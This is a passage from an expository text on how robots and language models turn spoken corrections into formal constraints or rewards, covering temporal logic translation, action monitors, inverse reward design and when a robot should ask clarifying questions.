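The alternative is to translate the sentence into a formula that a program can check. Most researchers use linear temporal logic, which describes how true-or-false statements change over time. For the coffee robot, the statements might be `upright` (the cup is level), `over_laptop` and `delivered`. The main operators are:

- always: `always upright` requires the cup to be level at every step;
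- never: `never over_laptop` is short for "always not";
- eventually: `eventually delivered` requires the coffee to arrive at some point;
- until: `upright until delivered` requires the cup to stay level up to the moment of delivery, and also requires the delivery to happen.

A weaker version of "until", called "weak until", doesn't require the delivery to happen. The cup must stay level up to the delivery, or throughout if the delivery never happens.

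This difference matters for ordinary sentences. Suppose the owner says, "Don't take the cup past the laptop before the lid is on." A translator could write either

`(not past_laptop) until lid_on`

or

`(not past_laptop) weak until lid_on`

| What the robot does | Until | Weak until |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the lid on, then passes the laptop | Allowed | Allowed |
| Passes the laptop, then puts the lid on | Violation | Violation |
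| Goes round the back and never uses a lid | Violation | Allowed |

The two formulas disagree only in the last case. Most owners would be happy with a robot that keeps an open cup well away from the laptop. But a robot with the stronger formula must put a lid on the cup for every trip, even if it never goes near the desk. A test in which the robot always uses a lid would not reveal which formula it has.

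The owner's original shout is harder to translate because it names an outcome. An engineer would probably use `never over_laptop` instead of the literal `never spilled_on_laptop`. It is easier to check, but it is already an interpretation of what the owner said.

Language models can translate a sentence into a constraint. In *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) built Lang2LTL, a system that does this in three steps. An example command is "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank."

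1. A language model picks out the phrases that refer to places: "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The program matches each phrase to the most similar entry in a map database, here a Walmart and a Chase branch, and replaces them with the letters A and B.
3. Another language model translates "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into `eventually A, and (not A) until B`. The program then puts the places back.

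Because the names are replaced with letters, the last model doesn't need any information about the city. In 21 cities that were new to it, Lang2LTL produced the right formula for 81.83% of commands. Finding the phrases and matching them to places each worked about 98% of the time, so most errors must have come from the structure of the sentence. On two sets of commands that other researchers collected, accuracy was 49% and 78%. When two places fit equally well, such as two branches of Starbucks, the system picks one at random.

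Even so, a formula has advantages over a program that a language model writes directly. Lang2LTL correctly interpreted 52 commands for a real four-legged robot, 12 of which were impossible to carry out. The planner detected these 12 and stopped. Code as Policies, which writes robot programs directly, produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52 commands and did not explicitly flag any as impossible.

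### A monitor for a robot's actions

After a constraint is translated, something still has to make the robot obey it. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) pairs a translator based on Lang2LTL with a monitor that checks each action before the robot takes it. The monitor turns the translated formula into an automaton, which works like a flow chart that records how far events have progressed. When the language model that controls the robot proposes an action, the monitor looks up where that action would lead. If the formula could no longer be satisfied from there, the monitor blocks the action and tells the language model why, and the model proposes another.

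The researchers compared this with adding the constraints to the language model's prompt. They tested both on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five constraints each. One set of constraints limited only the order or number of visits to four rooms, while the other also covered objects, such as a rule to close the fridge after opening it.

| System | Safe runs, rooms | Safe runs, objects | Tasks completed, rooms | Tasks completed, objects |
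|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 38% | 30% | 90% | 94% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 56% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Same, with wording corrected by experts | 54% | 62% | 100% | 96% |
| Monitor, formulas unchecked | 84% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| Monitor, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Clearer wording made little difference to the language model, so it was breaking rules even when they were stated plainly. With the monitor, the remaining violations came from mistranslated formulas, which also blocked some legitimate plans and lowered the completion rate.

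The 100% in the last row is not very surprising. A run counted as unsafe if it entered a state that the automaton marks as invalid, and the monitor uses the same automaton to block exactly those states. The monitor also got the position of everything from the simulator. Comparing the last two rows is more informative, because it shows how much the result depends on the translation.

On a real robot with up to ten constraints per task, the monitor again allowed no violations. The prompt-only version was safe in 34% of runs, and in none with more than five constraints. The researchers assumed here that the checked formulas were correct and that nothing mechanical failed.

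### Rules that engineers write in advance

A constraint can also be a condition on a single action. In PDDL, a standard language for automated planning, an engineer lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) presents SCLPlan, a system that uses these rules to supervise a language model. The language model first turns the user's request into a goal in PDDL. If a conventional planner can find a complete plan, the robot follows it. Otherwise the language model proposes one action at a time, and SCLPlan checks each action against the rules and tries to fill in any missing steps.

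On ALFWorld, a text-based benchmark with 134 household tasks, SCLPlan with GPT-4o-mini succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 35% for the language model alone. On a real four-legged robot, SCLPlan completed all ten tasks, while the language model alone completed five and the planner alone completed three.

The planner helped much less when requests were vague. It found a complete plan for 94% to 97% of the ALFWorld tasks, but only 0.4% to 1.6% of the time on 16 harder tasks such as "Cook an egg", for which the robot had no "cook" action. With GPT-4o, the system still completed 94% of these, mostly by following the language model's suggestions. A person had to judge every attempt because many different final states could count as a cooked egg.

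SCLPlan turns the user's words into the goal, but the engineer writes the hard constraints. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" would protect the laptop only if the engineer had already written a condition such as "the space below an open cup must be free of electronics".

*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces such conditions while the language model is writing the plan. For each possible next word, the program estimates the probability that the rest of the plan will satisfy the constraints, and multiplies the language model's probability for that word by this estimate. A word that leaves no valid way to finish gets a probability of zero, so the model can't write it. Doing this for every combination of words and household states would take 107 terabytes of memory on a typical task. Meta-Ctrl needs only 1.6 gigabytes because it checks spelling and format word by word and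 the conditions action by action.

| Test | Plans that run, before and after | Goals reached, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WAH-NL, 100 tasks | 1% → 100% | 0% → 47% |
| VirtualHome, action sequences | 24% → 98% | 21% → 90% |
| BEHAVIOR, action sequences | 16% → 89% | 10% → 34% |

The language models were small versions of Llama, and the gains are large. On two of the three tests, though, the middle column rises much more than the last. On WAH-NL, every plan ran without breaking a condition, but more than half failed to reach the goal, even though the test supplied the correct goal directly instead of an instruction in ordinary language.

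In a control experiment on VirtualHome that enforced only the format, 97% of plans ran but just 1.4% reached their goal, because the model wrote the shortest well-formed plans it could, which did nothing useful.

A prompt may not contain enough information to derive every constraint. Yidou-Weng and colleagues could derive 82% of the required conditions from the VirtualHome prompts but only 24% from the BEHAVIOR prompts, so for BEHAVIOR they added the benchmark's published classification of objects and some general rules.

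### How far the guarantee reaches

These systems can guarantee things that a learned reward can't. How much the guarantee is worth to the person who spoke is a separate question, and the doubt can be put as a short argument:

1. The checker guarantees that the robot's behaviour satisfies the formula.
2. The formula came from a reading of the speaker's sentence.
3. Therefore, the guarantee extends to what the speaker meant only if that reading was right.

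Yidou-Weng and colleagues largely accept this, stating that their guarantee applies only to the constraint as encoded. They also qualify the first premise, since on a real robot the checker relies on camera data. If the camera misses the laptop, `over_laptop` stays false while the coffee passes above the keyboard, and the checker detects no violation. In their tests on a real arm, all 60 plans satisfied the encoded conditions, but the robot completed only 51 of the tasks because it sometimes misidentified an object or lost its grip.

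A planner catches some misreadings of an instruction. In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning*, Siburian, Shirai and colleagues (2025) have an AI model write the whole planning problem from a picture and an instruction. They warn that the result may contain misidentified objects, missing conditions or invented goals. If the planner can't find a workable plan, for example because the robot's two arms would collide, the model receives a report and revises the problem. On five cooking tasks, this loop raised the average success rate by 32.9%. But the model revises the problem only when planning fails. If it writes "cup on the desk" when the user wanted the cup on the table, the planner can still find a workable plan, and the mistake goes uncorrected.

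Defenders of the formal approach reply that a formula is short enough for a person to inspect, and that the robot can use it on every later task once someone has approved it. Yang, Raman and colleagues cite research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. Their own results support this, because expert checking raised the share of safe runs from 84% and 94% to 100%. But those experts knew the logic and had written the original sentences, so they knew what each one meant. The laptop's owner knows what the sentence meant but doesn't know the logic, and an engineer who can read the formula later won't know what the owner meant by the sentence.

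The examples in the safety chip paper also show how easily a reader can miss a mistake. A diagram translates a sentence of the form "Don't do this before that" with the strong "until", while an appendix uses the weak one for the same form. The diagram also matches "fridge" to a freezer. One sample translation in the language model's prompt is backwards. The sentence is "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A", but the formula forbids picking up A before reaching B. The next sample sentence means essentially the same thing and has the correct formula. These are small slips in a careful paper, but specialists in this notation missed them.

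Formulas can also be long. "You can visit hallway at most three times" becomes a formula that mentions the hallway 13 times, and few people could tell at a glance whether it allows three visits or four.

A short formula can leave the difficult part to other code. An owner could approve `never over_laptop` in a second, but that other code decides whether the cup is over the laptop. If it checks only the area directly above the keyboard, the robot may carry a full cup an inch from the laptop's edge. The formula also omits the phone, and readers are less likely to notice an omission than an error. Inspecting a formula is therefore a good way for readers who know the notation to catch logical errors, such as a reversed order, but it is much less useful for checking what the terms refer to or finding what the speaker left out.

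The stronger argument for translating a sentence into a constraint is that the robot can reuse the result, so one careful check can cover thousands of trips. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) aims to add a statistical guarantee for the translation, though such guarantees generally limit the share of errors over many sentences and can't certify a particular one. But the robot also reuses any mistake in the translation. With Masked IRL, demonstrations can gradually correct a misreading, whereas a hard constraint is supposed to hold regardless of such evidence. If the translator turns the owner's shout into "never bring drinks to the desk", and the owner works at that desk, the robot won't deliver coffee there, however large the reward.

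Overly strict rules also cause practical problems. On BEHAVIOR, Meta-Ctrl's general rules about what the robot can do with each object rejected 17% of the benchmark's own correct plans. When its constraints make a task impossible, Meta-Ctrl falls back to enforcing only the format, so the robot gets a plan with no guarantee about its actions. The safety chip stops instead. In three tests where the constraints contradicted the task, it abandoned the task without breaking a rule, while both language models without a monitor continued and broke one. Stopping is better for the coffee robot because an owner who gets no coffee can see that something is wrong and ask why.

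## How a misread explanation becomes a wrong goal

An owner soon notices a misreading that makes a robot stop delivering coffee, but most misreadings have no such obvious effect. When the robot goes around the laptop, the owner stops correcting it. The robot then keeps a goal that may lead it to do something the owner doesn't want once somebody rearranges the table.

### Five kinds of misreading

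A robot can be wrong about which object the speaker meant. If there are two laptops on the table and the owner of one shouts, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot may protect a colleague's instead. A language model makes the same kind of mistake if it applies a driver's remark about a traffic cone to a puddle as well.

A robot can also identify the right laptop but misjudge how broadly the rule applies. The owner may want it to protect only that computer, all electronics, or everything on the table. Amin and colleagues mention a robot that learns to "avoid laptops" from a person who was keeping liquids away from anything water could damage.

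A shouted correction doesn't specify how much a preference matters, so the robot has difficulty choosing its weight. A robot that gives too little weight to avoiding the laptop will carry coffee over the keyboard whenever the way around is long, while one that gives it too much won't deliver coffee to anyone sitting at a computer.

The robot can drop a constraint too early or keep it too long. It might avoid the laptop until it has delivered the coffee, then carry the half-full cup back over the keys. Or it might still detour around the laptop months later when carrying a sealed flask. Tayal and colleagues point out that systems that store feedback can also preserve errors, because a poor note keeps affecting later tasks.

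A robot can mistake a reason for a command. Suppose it is carrying a drink and its owner says, "Go round the laptop, a spill would ruin it." The owner mentions the spill only to explain why the robot should avoid the laptop. If the robot treats "prevent spills" as a separate goal, the best way to achieve it is to bring an empty cup, even though the owner wants the drink.

Faulty reward code is a separate problem. A language model can interpret a sentence correctly and still write a program that rewards something else. The coffee program, for example, gave the delivery bonus at every step.

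### The laptop and the phone

Errors of breadth are the easiest to illustrate with numbers. Suppose the robot's reward is the negative of its route length in metres, with a further 1 subtracted if the route passes close to a protected object. The short route is 1.0 metre long. The detour is 1.4 metres long and stays clear of every object, so it scores −1.4 whichever objects are protected.

The robot has just taken the short route past the laptop, and the owner has shouted. The table shows the short route's score under three interpretations of the shout. Each score assumes that only one object is beside the route.

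| Object beside the short route | "Protect the laptop" | "Protect electronics" | "Protect everything" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | −2.0, takes the detour | −2.0, takes the detour | −2.0, takes the detour |
| Phone | −1.0, takes the short route | −2.0, takes the detour | −2.0, takes the detour |
| Wooden bowl | −1.0, takes the short route | −1.0, takes the short route | −2.0, takes the detour |

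When the laptop is there, the robot takes the detour under all three readings, so an owner who watches that trip can't tell which one it has adopted. If somebody then replaces the laptop with a phone, a robot with the narrowest reading carries the coffee straight past the phone. A robot with the broadest reading protects the phone, but it also detours around a bowl that coffee can't harm.

Repeating the laptop demonstration doesn't help the robot choose among the three rewards. Under the noisily rational model, a person who holds any of them would detour around the laptop about 65% of the time, so by Bayes' rule even a hundred demonstrations would leave their probabilities unchanged. A single demonstration with the phone is more informative. Someone who cares about electronics would detour around the phone 65% of the time, while someone who cares only about the laptop would do so 40% of the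 time. If the robot began with even odds between those two rewards, one detour around the phone would raise the probability of "protect electronics" to about 62%.

Praise can reinforce a misreading. In the example from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, one detour avoids both the laptop and the phone, and the user says, "Good, don't spill on my laptop." This approves the robot's behaviour but names only the laptop, so a literal listener would become more confident that only the laptop needs avoiding.

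An error in the size of a penalty can stay hidden in the same way. Any penalty above 0.4 sends the robot round the laptop, so the owner sees the same route whether the penalty is 1 or 5. But if a chair blocks that detour and the next way round is 3 metres long, the two penalties lead to different routes. The long route scores −3.0 under either penalty. The short route scores −2.0 with a penalty of 1, so the robot goes past the laptop, but −6.0 with a penalty of 5, so the robot takes the long route.

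Always choosing the broadest reading could easily lose more than it saves. If the owner cares about all electronics and the penalty is still 1, a robot that takes the short route past a phone scores −2.0 when it could have scored −1.4, a loss of 0.6. An unnecessary detour around a bowl loses only 0.4, but kitchens contain more bowls than phones, so the detours could lose more in total. A ruined phone probably deserves a much larger penalty than 1, which would favour the broad reading again, but the robot can't tell from the shout how large the penalty should be either.

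### Feedback applied where nobody meant it

Language models can also apply written feedback too broadly. For example, a user might tell a chatbot, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss," and find that it also stops using them in messages to friends.

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They collected 100 pieces of feedback that were each supposed to apply only in some situations. They wrote half themselves and got the rest from GPT-4. They gave the feedback to Mistral-7B, a small language model, and tested the model on questions where the feedback applied and questions where it didn't. Some of the questions where it didn't apply were similar to ones where it did. For example, one piece of feedback was to answer Python coding questions with code and no explanation, and one of the similar questions was whether Python or Julia was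 more popular for language processing.

In the table, the first score measures how much better the model followed the feedback than it had before, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much its behaviour changed on questions where it should have stayed the same, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | Where the feedback applies | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
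| Same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Same, plus original answers to other questions | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Training on pairs of revised and original answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO, the researchers' method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The first row shows the ordinary way to give a chatbot feedback. The prompt told the model to use the feedback only where it was relevant, but the model's behaviour on unrelated questions still changed a great deal. Asking the model to think about relevance before answering halved this effect but also removed much of the feedback's benefit. The model became less likely to use the feedback on any question, without getting much better at recognising where it applied.

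C3PO gives the model examples from both sides of the boundary:

1. GPT-4 lists the kinds of question to which the feedback might apply. It then writes some questions where it does apply and some that look similar but where it doesn't. A third set of unrelated questions comes from an existing collection.
2. The model answers all of them, then revises its answers to the first set to follow the feedback.
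3. Training teaches the model to prefer its revised answers on the first set and to keep giving its original answers on the other two.

For "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the first set might include "Carry this soup to the desk", and the similar-looking set might include "Bring me my laptop". A robot that had misread the shout as "stay away from laptops" would fail the second request. Examples like these could correct the misreading before the robot acted on it.

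The weakness is that GPT-4 sets the boundary. It wrote the boundary questions for both training and testing, and it graded most of the answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn a boundary drawn by another model, but not that the boundary matches what the user meant. This matters more for the owner's shout, where GPT-4 would have to infer whether the phone is covered, than for the emoji request, which states its limits.

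The scores for feedback in the prompt come from a small model released in 2023, and stronger models may do much better. Stephan and colleagues suggest studying how the complexity of the feedback interacts with the model's ability.

### Corrections that no feature can explain

In the phone example, the robot could have arrived at the right reading. Sometimes it can't, because the person cares about something the robot has no feature for. The robot may then attribute the correction to whichever feature happens to fit.

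Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) observed this with a real robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot considered three features, including distance from the laptop and from the table, but had no feature for the person.

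The researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies so that the coffee wouldn't spill on their clothes. In one arrangement, none of the robot's features explained the resulting paths. In another, people started from a different position, and some of the paths that avoided the body also stayed well away from the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. This first kind of misreading is an error about the object, and it can occur even when no one says anything ambiguous.

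Bobu and colleagues' method is meant to detect when a robot can't explain what a person is doing. It uses β, a measure of how reliably people choose the better option. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it together with the feature weights. β comes out high if some set of weights makes the person's movement look sensible. It comes out low if the movement looks clumsy under every set, which suggests that the robot's features are inadequate. When people were avoiding the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right weights.

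A correction by hand is harder to judge than a full demonstration, because it is only a brief push and the robot must respond quickly. The estimate is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and k and λ are constants. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes it straight down, so u is close to u* and β is large. Someone who is trying to turn the cup upright may push mostly sideways and lower it a little by accident. A much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so β is small. If k and λ are both 1, an excess of 0.1 in the squared force gives a β of 5, and an excess of 5 gives a β of 0.1.

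The robot converts β into a probability p that the correction concerns something it can represent, then scales its lesson accordingly:

new weights = old weights − α × p × (change in features)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns overall, and the minus sign is there because the weights belong to a cost function. When p is near zero, the robot learns almost nothing from the push. This is useful because even corrections about an unknown feature noticeably changed the known features, and a robot without this safeguard would learn from those accidental changes.

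Twelve participants then corrected the arm while it was learning. In some tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. For example, the cup was at the wrong angle and the robot had no feature for angle. Estimating β significantly reduced regret in these tasks (p = 0.001) but made no difference in tasks where the robot had the feature. Participants reported less unintended learning but did not say that the robot understood them significantly better. Their answer seems right, since the robot had avoided learning something false but still could not represent what they wanted.

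If the owner shoved the arm while shouting "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and the robot had no feature for laptops, this method would ignore the words and probably leave the weights unchanged.

The paths that avoided both the person and the laptop show the method's main limitation. The wrong explanation fit those movements well, so β was high and did not indicate a problem. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as robots consider more hypotheses, because a larger set is more likely to contain one that fits. This is a concern for systems that use language models to write new features, because they can produce a plausible feature for almost any correction, so few corrections will look inexplicable.

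### Why the error is hard to see

The argument that misreadings are dangerous, even when the robot's behaviour looks right, can be set out in premises:

1. A robot settles on a reading of a remark largely from the situation in which somebody made it.
2. In that situation, several readings produce the same behaviour.
3. The person judges the robot by its behaviour.
4. The robot will later meet situations where those readings produce different behaviour.
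5. A better planner gets a higher score on the robot's own reward, whether or not that reward matches the person's.
6. Therefore, a person can approve a robot that has the wrong goal, and improving its planner can make its later behaviour worse.

The first premise needs some qualification for robots that use language models, because they also draw on general knowledge. That knowledge makes them more likely to start with the reading "protect electronics" than "protect rectangular objects". But the corrected trip still can't show which reading is right, since both rules would send the robot round the laptop.

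The experiment with people protecting their clothes supports the second premise, but it also shows that the problem does not always occur. Other participants in the same arrangement kept the robot away from their bodies with a path that clearly did not avoid the laptop. When the robot used all 12 paths together, its confidence in the laptop explanation dropped. Varied corrections can therefore help distinguish between the explanations, but an owner who is happy with the robot has no reason to provide them.

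Most owners can judge a robot only by its behaviour, but engineers can also inspect its features or reward code. In the phone example, an engineer who looked at the feature list would find a laptop listed but no phone.

How much the fourth premise matters depends on the home. If the laptop never moves and nobody puts a phone on the table, the narrow reading causes no harm. Few households could keep everything in place for a week, though a factory can sometimes keep its equipment in fixed positions for years.

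The premise about planners is the most disputable, because better planning often helps. Suppose a weak planner finds only the short route, which passes a laptop and scores −2.0 under both the robot's reward and the owner's. A better planner finds the detour, which scores −1.4 under both. Now suppose the short route passes a phone instead, and the robot protects only laptops while the owner cares about phones as well. If the weak planner finds only the detour, it still scores −1.4 under both rewards. The better planner also finds the short route and takes it, which raises the robot's reward to −1.0 but lowers the owner's to −2.0.

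So a stronger planner helps when the reading is right for the situation and can do harm when it is wrong. The example shows that this can happen but not how often. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so an agent optimises an approximation to it. The paper assumes that, for a given true reward, the approximation doesn't depend on the environment where the agent will act. The owner's shout is similar, because the owner chose those words before anyone had put a phone on the table.

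Better language models may make errors of common sense rare, which would remove at least part of the problem. The FLEX and GIFT experiments both used GPT-4o, which is no longer among the strongest models, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes about what coffee can damage.

Even a better model can't infer a private preference that nothing in its input reveals. Suppose two owners shout the same sentence over identical tables. One would be upset about a wet phone, while the other keeps the phone in a waterproof case and would rather have hot coffee. A language model that receives the same words and picture from both has no basis for treating them differently. If nine in ten owners care about their phones, the best guess is still wrong for one in ten. To do better for those owners, the robot needs more information, such as a record of earlier trips or an answer to a question.

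A better model could detect that the sentence is ambiguous. Current methods don't always account for this. Amin and colleagues list as a limitation that GIFT neither calibrates its confidence in the purpose it infers nor abstains when the purpose is uncertain.

### A stated goal as evidence

A robot can avoid committing to one reading by treating the goal it receives as a clue to what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* for rewards that an engineer writes by hand. They argue that a written reward is reliable only for the situations its designer had in mind.

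"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for dirt, grass and targets, and tests it on maps that contain nothing else. The robot then comes across lava. Her reward includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight into it.

On Alice's maps, a reward that penalised lava would have led to exactly the same behaviour as the one she wrote. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about whether she minds lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this with a version of the noisily rational model:

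P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward the robot would earn on the designer's maps if it followed the stated reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward to state. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable true rewards from the stated one. In one approximation, it treats the stated reward as β demonstrations of good behaviour on those maps. A more skilful designer counts as more demonstrations, but if none of them include lava, they can't show the robot what to do about it, however many there are.

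Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners usually infer that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant "all" could have said so.

The same reasoning applies to the owner's shout. Suppose only the laptop was on the table at the time, and the robot first interprets the shout as "protect the laptop". A penalty for passing a phone would have made no difference on that table, so the robot should remain as uncertain about phones as it was before. If a phone had been lying beside the detour, however, a robot protecting only the laptop would have carried the coffee past it. An owner who cared about the phone would have been more likely to mention it, so silence would be some evidence that the owner did not care about it.

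To decide what to do about the phone, the robot can follow Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: it considers a sample of plausible true rewards and chooses the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. The short route past the phone scores −2.0 in the worst case and the detour scores −1.4, so the robot takes the detour. In simulated maps with lava, a robot that planned with this kind of caution entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square.

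Unfortunately, the same calculation also sends the robot around the bowl. The owner didn't mention bowls either, so in the worst case they need protection too, and the robot behaves as if it had been told to "protect everything". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid not only lava but also an unexpected pot of gold.

Using the average instead of the worst case would avoid the bowl problem. If p is the probability that an object needs protection, the short route scores −1 − p on average, and the robot should take the detour only when p is above 0.4. A language model might put p at 0.9 for a phone and 0.05 for a wooden bowl, so the robot would sensibly take the detour for the phone and the short route for the bowl. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject averages because they don't account for how uncertain the robot is, which is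 a serious fault with lava. For bowls and phones, where a mistake is tolerable, the average looks like the better rule, as long as the probabilities are roughly right.

The method also assumes that the stated reward works fairly well in the situations its author considered, and a follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps this assumption. This is a bigger limitation for speech than for written rewards. An engineer who has tested a reward can usually meet the assumption, but somebody shouting at a moving robot arm may not. For example, a literal ban on spills would still allow the robot to hold an open cup an inch above the keyboard.

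The robot must also know which situations the author had in mind. Alice can give the robot her set of test maps, but the laptop's owner has no such set and might have been thinking about that table, the whole house or only the next two seconds. If the robot wrongly assumes that the owner was also thinking about the phone, it will take their silence about it as permission.

The true reward also has to be among the candidates, or close to one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used weighted sums of features as candidates, and they warn that the method would probably fail if, for example, the robot had to identify terrain from raw colour values. The method did less well when the designer's reward relied on a program that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. Those labels are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements, so it was harder for the robot to find weights that matched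 the designer's reward and to work out how uncertain those weights were.

Their simple model of a designer's mistakes also leaves out consistent biases, such as people's habit of mentioning only the most expensive object. They did not test the method with human designers. They expected the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for choosing which questions to ask the designer next.

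## Checking whether an explanation was understood

A robot that is unsure how to interpret a remark can try to find out what the person meant, rather than plan around its uncertainty. It can ask the person a question, state the goal it has learned and wait for an objection, or show what it would do in a new situation.

Suppose the owner shouts, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and the robot can't tell whether the warning covers only the laptop or all electronics.

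| Check | Example | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Should I keep coffee away from your phone too?" | Which of the robot's candidate readings is right | Anything that isn't among the candidates |
| State the goal | "I'll keep drinks away from the laptop." | A reading that is too narrow or too broad, if the owner notices | Faults in the reward code behind the sentence |
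| Show | A simulated trip past a phone | What the reward and the planner do together | Situations outside the simulation |

If the robot says "I'll keep drinks away from the laptop," its owner may reply that the phone matters too, even if phones were never among the robot's candidates. But the sentence wouldn't reveal a fault in the code behind it, such as the repeated delivery bonus in the coffee program, while a simulated trip would.

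How informative a simulated trip is depends on the scene. A replay of the trip that the owner corrected looks the same under both readings, so the owner's verdict on it provides no information. When a phone is beside the short route instead, the two readings lead to different routes. If the readings start out equally likely, the owner's verdict then provides one bit of information, enough to determine which reading is correct.

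He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had a program choose such scenes for engineers. The program treats the reward that an engineer has written as evidence about the true reward, as in inverse reward design. For each candidate scene it estimates

information gain = uncertainty about the reward now − expected uncertainty after the engineer responds

The program proposes the scene with the highest gain, the engineer revises the reward to work there too, and the cycle repeats. He and Dragan tested this on a simulated self-driving car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. The program tended to propose scenes where the current reward failed, so the car's behaviour in unseen scenes improved faster.

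Such a program can propose a table with a phone only if its simulator contains phones. He and Dragan concede in a footnote that a robot may fail in unanticipated ways if its environment differs drastically from the test scenes.

### When a question is worth asking

Most questions aren't worth interrupting someone to ask, because the answer wouldn't change what the robot does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that help people make decisions, uses an optimisation program to calculate how much worse a plan could turn out if a fact stayed unknown. As a control, it includes facts that don't change the best plan. For the coffee robot, the colour of the laptop would be such a fact.

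A robot can make a similar estimate before it asks a question. It keeps several readings of the explanation, each with a probability, and looks for a situation where the best action differs between them. It then compares its expected reward with and without an answer. If the difference is larger than the penalty for asking, it should ask.

In the earlier phone example, the short route scores −1.0 if the owner cares only about the laptop and −2.0 if the owner cares about all electronics. The detour scores −1.4 in both cases. If the owner truthfully told the robot which of these they cared about, it would always pick the better route.

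| Chance that the owner means electronics | Best route without asking | Expected reward without asking | Expected reward with an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Short | −1.05 | −1.02 | 0.03 |
| 50% | Detour | −1.40 | −1.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% | Detour | −1.40 | −1.36 | 0.04 |
| 5%, but a wet phone costs 5 instead of 1 | Short | −1.25 | −1.02 | 0.23 |

If the penalty for an interruption is 0.1, the robot should ask in the second and fourth cases. The fourth is more surprising, because the robot is already 95% sure that the owner means only the laptop. A rule such as "ask when you are less than 90% sure" would keep it silent, though a mistake would carry a large penalty. In the second case, a larger penalty for a wet phone would make no difference, because the robot takes the detour if it doesn't ask, and an answer can only save it an unnecessary 40 centimetres.

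The values in the table are for a single trip. At 90%, the answer is worth only 0.04, but if the robot remembers it for ten similar trips, it is worth 0.4, which easily justifies asking one question.

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimates the probabilities in this calculation. The model proposes some questions, gives each possible goal a probability, predicts how the user would answer, and revises the probabilities after each predicted answer. The program then subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value. It asks the best question if the result is positive and otherwise acts without asking.

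In tests on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping from vague requests, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking whenever confidence fell below a threshold. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the underlying rule to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The new part is that the probabilities come from a language model. If the model gives "electronics" a probability of 1% when it should be 50%, the robot will wrongly decide not to ask.

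People also give wrong answers. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI systems that remember their users' preferences, analyses a simple case where every mistake carries a penalty of 1. The system should ask only if its chance of a mistake without asking is higher than the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer. If both of these are 0.1, it should ask only when it would otherwise be wrong more than 20% of the time. The proof assumes that a mistaken "yes" is as likely as a mistaken "no", but an owner who wants to end the conversation may say "no" by mistake more often.

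### Asking at a chosen error rate

The calculation above needs a number for the damage to a phone, which the owner's shout doesn't supply. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, avoid this problem by letting the user choose how often the robot may be wrong. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here".
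2. The model gives each letter a score.
3. The program discards every option that scores below a cut-off.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. Ren and colleagues collect 400 scenarios, mark the right option in each, and record the score the model gave it. If the user accepts errors in 15% of cases, the cut-off is roughly the 60th lowest of these scores, so about 85% of the right options reach it. They then adjust the cut-off slightly to allow for chance in which scenarios they collected.

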